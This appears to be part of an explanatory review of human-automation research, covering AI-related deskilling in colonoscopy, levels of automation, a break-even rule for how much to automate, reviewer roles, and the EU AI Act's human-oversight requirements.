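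Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in 795 examinations before the introduction to 22.4 per cent in 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and an odds ratio of 0.69 for exposure to AI in an analysis that also included the patient's age and sex.

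If the AI caused this, it matters for the critical boundary, because a system that detects polyps leaves every treatment decision to the doctor and should do little harm when it is off. But the study was observational. After AI was introduced, chance decided which patients had it, but the comparison between before and after was not randomised. Anything else that changed over those months, such as how busy the clinics were, could have contributed. All four centres introduced AI, so there was no clinic without it for comparison.

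The study also does not show whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted it, told Rogelberg (2025) of *Fortune* that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the reason. A doctor used to a machine that points out polyps may search less carefully without it, yet still recognise every polyp they look at. A reminder could fix that in a day, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations, where they know that someone is scoring them, would help to distinguish the two.

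### Nobody froze the screen

None of these explanations requires a loss of situation awareness. The table shows how each study meets the two requirements and what could explain its result.

| Study | Degrees of AI help assigned | Condition tested | What poor results could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Two | AI wrong | Accepting bad advice or a default |
| He and colleagues | Four, two of which have no clear order | AI wrong | The agent's errors, or people's failure to correct them |
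| Bastani and colleagues | Two | AI withdrawn | Skill never learned |
| Shen and Tamkin | One | AI withdrawn | Skill never learned |
| Liu and colleagues | One | AI withdrawn | Missed practice, less persistence |
| Budzyń and colleagues | One | AI off | Skill lost, or less careful searching |

Shen and Tamkin's quiz is closest to Endsley's second level, comprehension, but it tested knowledge of the library after the work was over. In a test like SAGAT, a researcher would interrupt a programmer while an agent was changing a program and ask which files the agent had changed, whether the program still worked, and what the next change was likely to break. The researcher would repeat the test with agents that do different amounts of the work, and then let the agent make a mistake.

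Whether such a test would find the old pattern probably depends on the tool. A chatbot's answer stays on the screen while the user thinks, so someone who loses track can reread it. An agent that works while its user looks elsewhere is closer to the 747's autopilot, because the situation the user has to understand keeps changing.

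## How should people be kept involved in decisions?

Keeping a person involved in a decision has a drawback in every routine case and may help in the few cases where the machine fails. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how much better people handle failures when they have been involved. People who only approve a machine's choices may cope little better than people who only watch it. Leaving people some of the choosing and some of the hands-on work, and accepting somewhat worse routine results, best fits the experiments. This does not help when a failure leaves no time to act. It also goes further than the human oversight that European law will require from December 2027.

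### The break-even failure rate

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a simple rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch a system for faults. They compare the expected cost of each, which is the average cost over many cases. The calculation needs the probability of a fault, p, and how often the person and the machine each miss a fault (m) or raise a false alarm (f). It also needs the cost of each error, counted here relative to a correct decision:

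expected cost = p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm).

The person or the automation should monitor the system, whichever has the lower expected cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman add that designers can compare different modes of automation in the same way.

The same reasoning gives a rule for how much to automate. Suppose a higher degree of automation brings an extra gain B in each case where the automation works and an extra loss F in each case where it fails. If it fails in a share p of cases, its average advantage over the lower degree is

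(1 − p) × B − p × F,

which is positive only if p is below B/(B + F).

In an invented example, a hospital has a program that recommends a dose and is considering one that also sets the infusion pump. Setting the pump automatically saves two minutes of a nurse's time per patient, so B = 2. When the program is wrong, a nurse who no longer sets the pump notices the error later, and the hospital values the extra harm at 198 minutes of work, so F = 198. F excludes harm that would have happened with either program. The break-even failure rate is 2/(2 + 198), or 1 per cent, so the hospital should automate the pump only if the program is wrong for fewer than one patient in a hundred.

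The rule treats F as fixed, but Bainbridge's argument implies that F grows as failures become rarer. Endsley calls this problem the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). In the hospital, halving the failure rate to 0.5 per cent would turn a break-even system into one that saves a minute per patient. But if nurses become slower to catch wrong doses because they rarely see them, and F rises from 198 to 398, the saving disappears. No one appears to have measured how fast F grows, so a designer cannot assume that better reliability will justify more automation.

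A low failure rate is also hard to establish. A hospital would need about 300 cases in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 600 to be as confident that it is below 0.5 per cent. Even then, future patients would have to resemble those in the trial. Converting harm to a patient into minutes of a nurse's time is a moral judgement. Averages may also be the wrong thing to compare, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. For example, the operator of a nuclear plant might refuse a small chance of a catastrophe regardless of the average outcome.

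### Choosing, approving, vetoing and monitoring

A designer who stops short of full automation has to decide what the person will do. The table lists four roles and the nearest levels for each on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Selects the action, perhaps with a recommendation | Nothing happens | 1 to 4 |
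| Approving | Accepts or rejects the machine's choice | Nothing happens | 5 |
| Vetoing | Can stop the machine's choice in time | The machine acts | 6 |
| Monitoring | Watches, and steps in if something looks wrong | The machine acts | 7 and above |

Approval protects people only if they judge what they approve, so it may not be much safer than a veto. Kaber and Endsley classed people who only approve decisions as out of the loop, like those who only monitor. In the navigation experiment, people who approved decisions and people who could veto them had about the same awareness.

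Kaber and Endsley distinguish monitors from supervisors, who may choose a plan for dealing with an error, direct the system towards a new goal, or take over part of the work for a while. Designers who cannot leave every decision to people could at least leave them these three choices.

One experiment with pilots suggests that keeping the final decision can help people stay alert to other work while automation is running properly. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked and monitored by hand while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer also made the release decision. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they made that decision themselves. The experiment does not show whether they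 would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule can also tell a designer whether an approval step is worth having, because the approver's job is to detect the machine's errors. A miss is a wrong recommendation that the person accepts, and a false alarm is a good one that the person rejects. To continue the invented example, suppose that:

- the program recommends a wrong dose for one patient in a hundred, and each wrong dose that gets through does harm worth 200 minutes;
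- the nurse takes half a minute to check each dose;
- the nurse rejects 2 per cent of the correct doses, at a cost of 10 minutes each.

Checking then takes about 0.7 minutes per patient. It would save an average of two minutes per patient if the nurse caught every wrong dose, so the nurse has to catch more than about 35 per cent of them for the check to be worthwhile. If the program erred for only one patient in a thousand, checking would take more time than it saved even if the nurse caught every error. A hospital might still want the check if a wrong dose could kill, but it would have to count the harm as far greater than this calculation does.

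The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on what they see. In the experiment with illegal social media posts, people coped much better with wrong advice when they saw arguments about several provisions than when they saw one recommendation. Half of the advice on illegal posts in that experiment was wrong, and people probably catch a smaller share of errors when only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. A stricter design would ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Reviewers would then be choosing again instead of approving, and the organisation would lose most of the time the machine had saved.

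### Leaving people some of the work

Onnasch and colleagues advise leaving operators some part in both selecting and carrying out actions, which involves more than approving them. They say this probably keeps the risk of operators performing poorly when they return to manual work comparatively low, but they do not claim that it removes the risk.

A designer who leaves out some automation loses the gain it would bring in routine work. In the space capsule, the aid that also carried out repairs cut the time that oxygen was out of range by about a quarter compared with the aid that only recommended them. A designer who followed the advice to automate less would have given up that gain in every routine repair, but the students would still have been able to control the capsule by hand.

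Having people choose what to do and having them do the work protect against different failures. The evidence for a critical boundary at the point where the machine takes over choosing is weak, and the capsule results suggest that doing the work matters more for recovering from a breakdown. Choosing probably matters more when the machine keeps running but gives bad advice, as it did to the pilots dealing with icing.

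People also have a reason to keep making decisions even when automation works correctly. The choice of treatment depends on the diagnosis and on how one weighs an unnecessary operation against an untreated disease. If a program weighs these differently from the patient or physician, it may recommend a treatment they would reject, even if its diagnosis is correct.

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by an expert panel of the National Academies, recommends high levels of automation for choosing actions when there is little uncertainty or risk. For riskier or more uncertain tasks, it recommends that the computer do no more than suggest a preferred option. Designers who want to go further should have to prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork. These recommendations are based on expert judgement, not experimental results, but they are easier to apply than a general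 preference for moderate automation.

Designers can also reduce the drawbacks of keeping people involved by varying the division of work over time. Endsley's presentation *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes shifting the level of autonomy for a task as needs change. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similarly encouraged airlines to find opportunities for pilots to practise flying by hand. This practice maintains skill but does not tell a pilot what the aircraft is doing when the autopilot disengages. Displays are more promising for that. In Trapsilawati's experiments, a side view of aircraft altitudes reduced the harm from bad advice without removing any automation.

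Another option is to let people experience an automation failure during training. Onnasch and colleagues mention research in which such training changed how people worked with automation. None of the experiments they pooled had used it, so the losses in those experiments may be larger than for people who had already seen the machine fail.

### When no one has time to step in

All these measures assume that the person can notice a failure, decide what to do and act before harm is done. This is often not true in partly automated driving. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, a talk on vehicle safety, Kaber (2019) points out that drivers let the car manage small deviations but remain responsible for taking over at a moment's notice when something complicated and dangerous happens.

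Kaber sorts road hazards by how complicated a response they require. Cars can already handle the simple, frequent ones. Drivers must take over for the moderately difficult ones, which engineers hope to automate next. Neither drivers nor cars can handle the hardest. Because the car deals with the simple hazards, drivers get less practice, and their skill at the moderate ones fades. If it fades faster than engineers can automate those hazards, driving becomes less safe even as the technology improves. Kaber says the same thing happened when airlines introduced highly automated cockpits. His argument is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how fast drivers lose skill.

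If the driver could not react in time at either degree of automation, the higher degree causes no extra loss when it fails, so F is zero and the expected-cost rule favours more automation. But the choice that matters then is whether to use the machine in those conditions at all. A carmaker could restrict the system to roads where it can stop safely by itself, or add a second automatic system such as emergency braking. People would still make decisions, but earlier, when they set the limits within which the machine may act.

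A veto fails in the same way if its time limit is too short for a real check. Lorenz and colleagues' capsule experiment allowed enough time, but someone who has two seconds to object, or hundreds of decisions to review in a day, is effectively only monitoring. Involvement also achieves little if the person never had the skill to judge the result, as when a chatbot user approves a contract they could not have written.

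### Do levels of automation help designers?

The rule and the four roles are both based on the assumption that designers can usefully compare one division of work with another. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation help designers do this. In 2018, they and other specialists responded to an article by Kaber about the future of levels-of-automation models.

Critics of levels of automation draw their strongest evidence from airlines that tried to use them. In 2013 the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which reported to the FAA, published 29 findings on how airlines use cockpit automation. Several airlines had written policies that ranked the automation in a simple hierarchy. These airlines concluded from experience that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system separately and in many combinations.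 Two combinations can each automate something the other does not, which makes them hard to rank. The airlines then changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. Clinton Chapman of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, said a technical group had been discussing Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Endsley and Kaber's ten levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This was only one room of engineers, but they are the people the models are supposed to help.

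A more theoretical objection is that designers would need large amounts of human performance data, matched to a new design's conditions, to predict how people will perform with it. Price wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would, and Jamieson and Skraaning think he has been proved right. They suspect the concept of levels itself is at fault, so finer levels would not predict any better. Levels also leave out questions that came up in their design work on highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or a single one, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it.

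Sheridan, who helped to invent the scale, writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 report was never meant to guide system design. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a summary of the 2018 exchange, quotes his view that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected large systems to still be designed mostly by experience and trial and error.

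Researchers who defend levels of automation accept some of the criticism. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepted that the results of individual experiments conflict, but argued that levels are convenient and that researchers should not discard them before they have something better. He wanted more detailed levels that describe how people respond to each one. In his 2019 talk, he proposed that designers use levels only at the concept stage, to list feasible ways of dividing the work, and turn to other methods once they have prototypes and operating data. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that the tradeoff model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design if researchers simplify parts of it and elaborate others. Endsley treated the level of automation as one of several design choices, along with which function to automate,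 when to automate it and how the interface supports awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a system's position on a scale of automation levels does not predict performance. The conflicting results of the box game and the nuclear simulator study support this. But Jamieson and Skraaning's examples are mainly evidence against ranking whole systems. The airlines that abandoned their hierarchies still had to decide which features a pilot should use in which situation, and a designer still has to decide who selects an action and who carries it out. Levels can help designers notice options they might overlook, such as a machine that offers arguments without a recommendation.

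The expected-cost rule does not need a ranking either, because it uses B and F for two particular designs. A manufacturer can estimate both by testing the designs with their intended users and making the automation fail. But Price's objection still applies to F, because few organisations can run enough trained crews through enough unexpected failures to measure it well.

### What European law will require

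The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its aims, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article also requires them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

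These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

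Article 14 lists what people must be able to do, but it doesn't require them to choose actions or carry them out. A person who monitors a system and can stop it might satisfy the article if the risks are modest enough. By Kaber and Endsley's definition, that person would be out of the loop. Onnasch and colleagues' advice is therefore stricter than the law, but it has a different purpose. They wanted operators to be able to resume a task after a breakdown, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people affected by an AI system, such as job applicants.

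This difference changes which part of the advice is useful. If a program that screens applications stops working, recruiters can read the applications themselves the next day, and sending rejection letters by hand would not have protected anyone. The greater danger is that a recruiter accepts a bad recommendation, so the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people were given wrong advice. Those experiments suggest that recruiters should see reasons for and against a candidate, or form their own view before they see the program's ranking.

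That evidence is also a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias can achieve much. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the capsule experiment had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. A warning about over-reliance might have made them think harder about those readings, but it could as easily have led them to open more readings without doing so. Stopping the system may not be enough either, as when the captain of Flight 006 switched off his autopilot. The Act's requirement that the system stop in a safe state is therefore at least as important as the stop button.

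The article sets its strictest requirement for remote biometric identification, which matches people to a database by features such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. In practice they look at the same two photographs and the same suggested match, so they will tend to make the same mistakes and together catch fewer than three quarters.

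Article 14 does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch for oversight to count as effective, but an organisation could measure the share its own reviewers catch. It could insert known errors into the recommendations they see, then count how many of those errors and how many sound recommendations they reject. Those two figures and an estimate of the system's error rate are most of what is needed to apply Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule.
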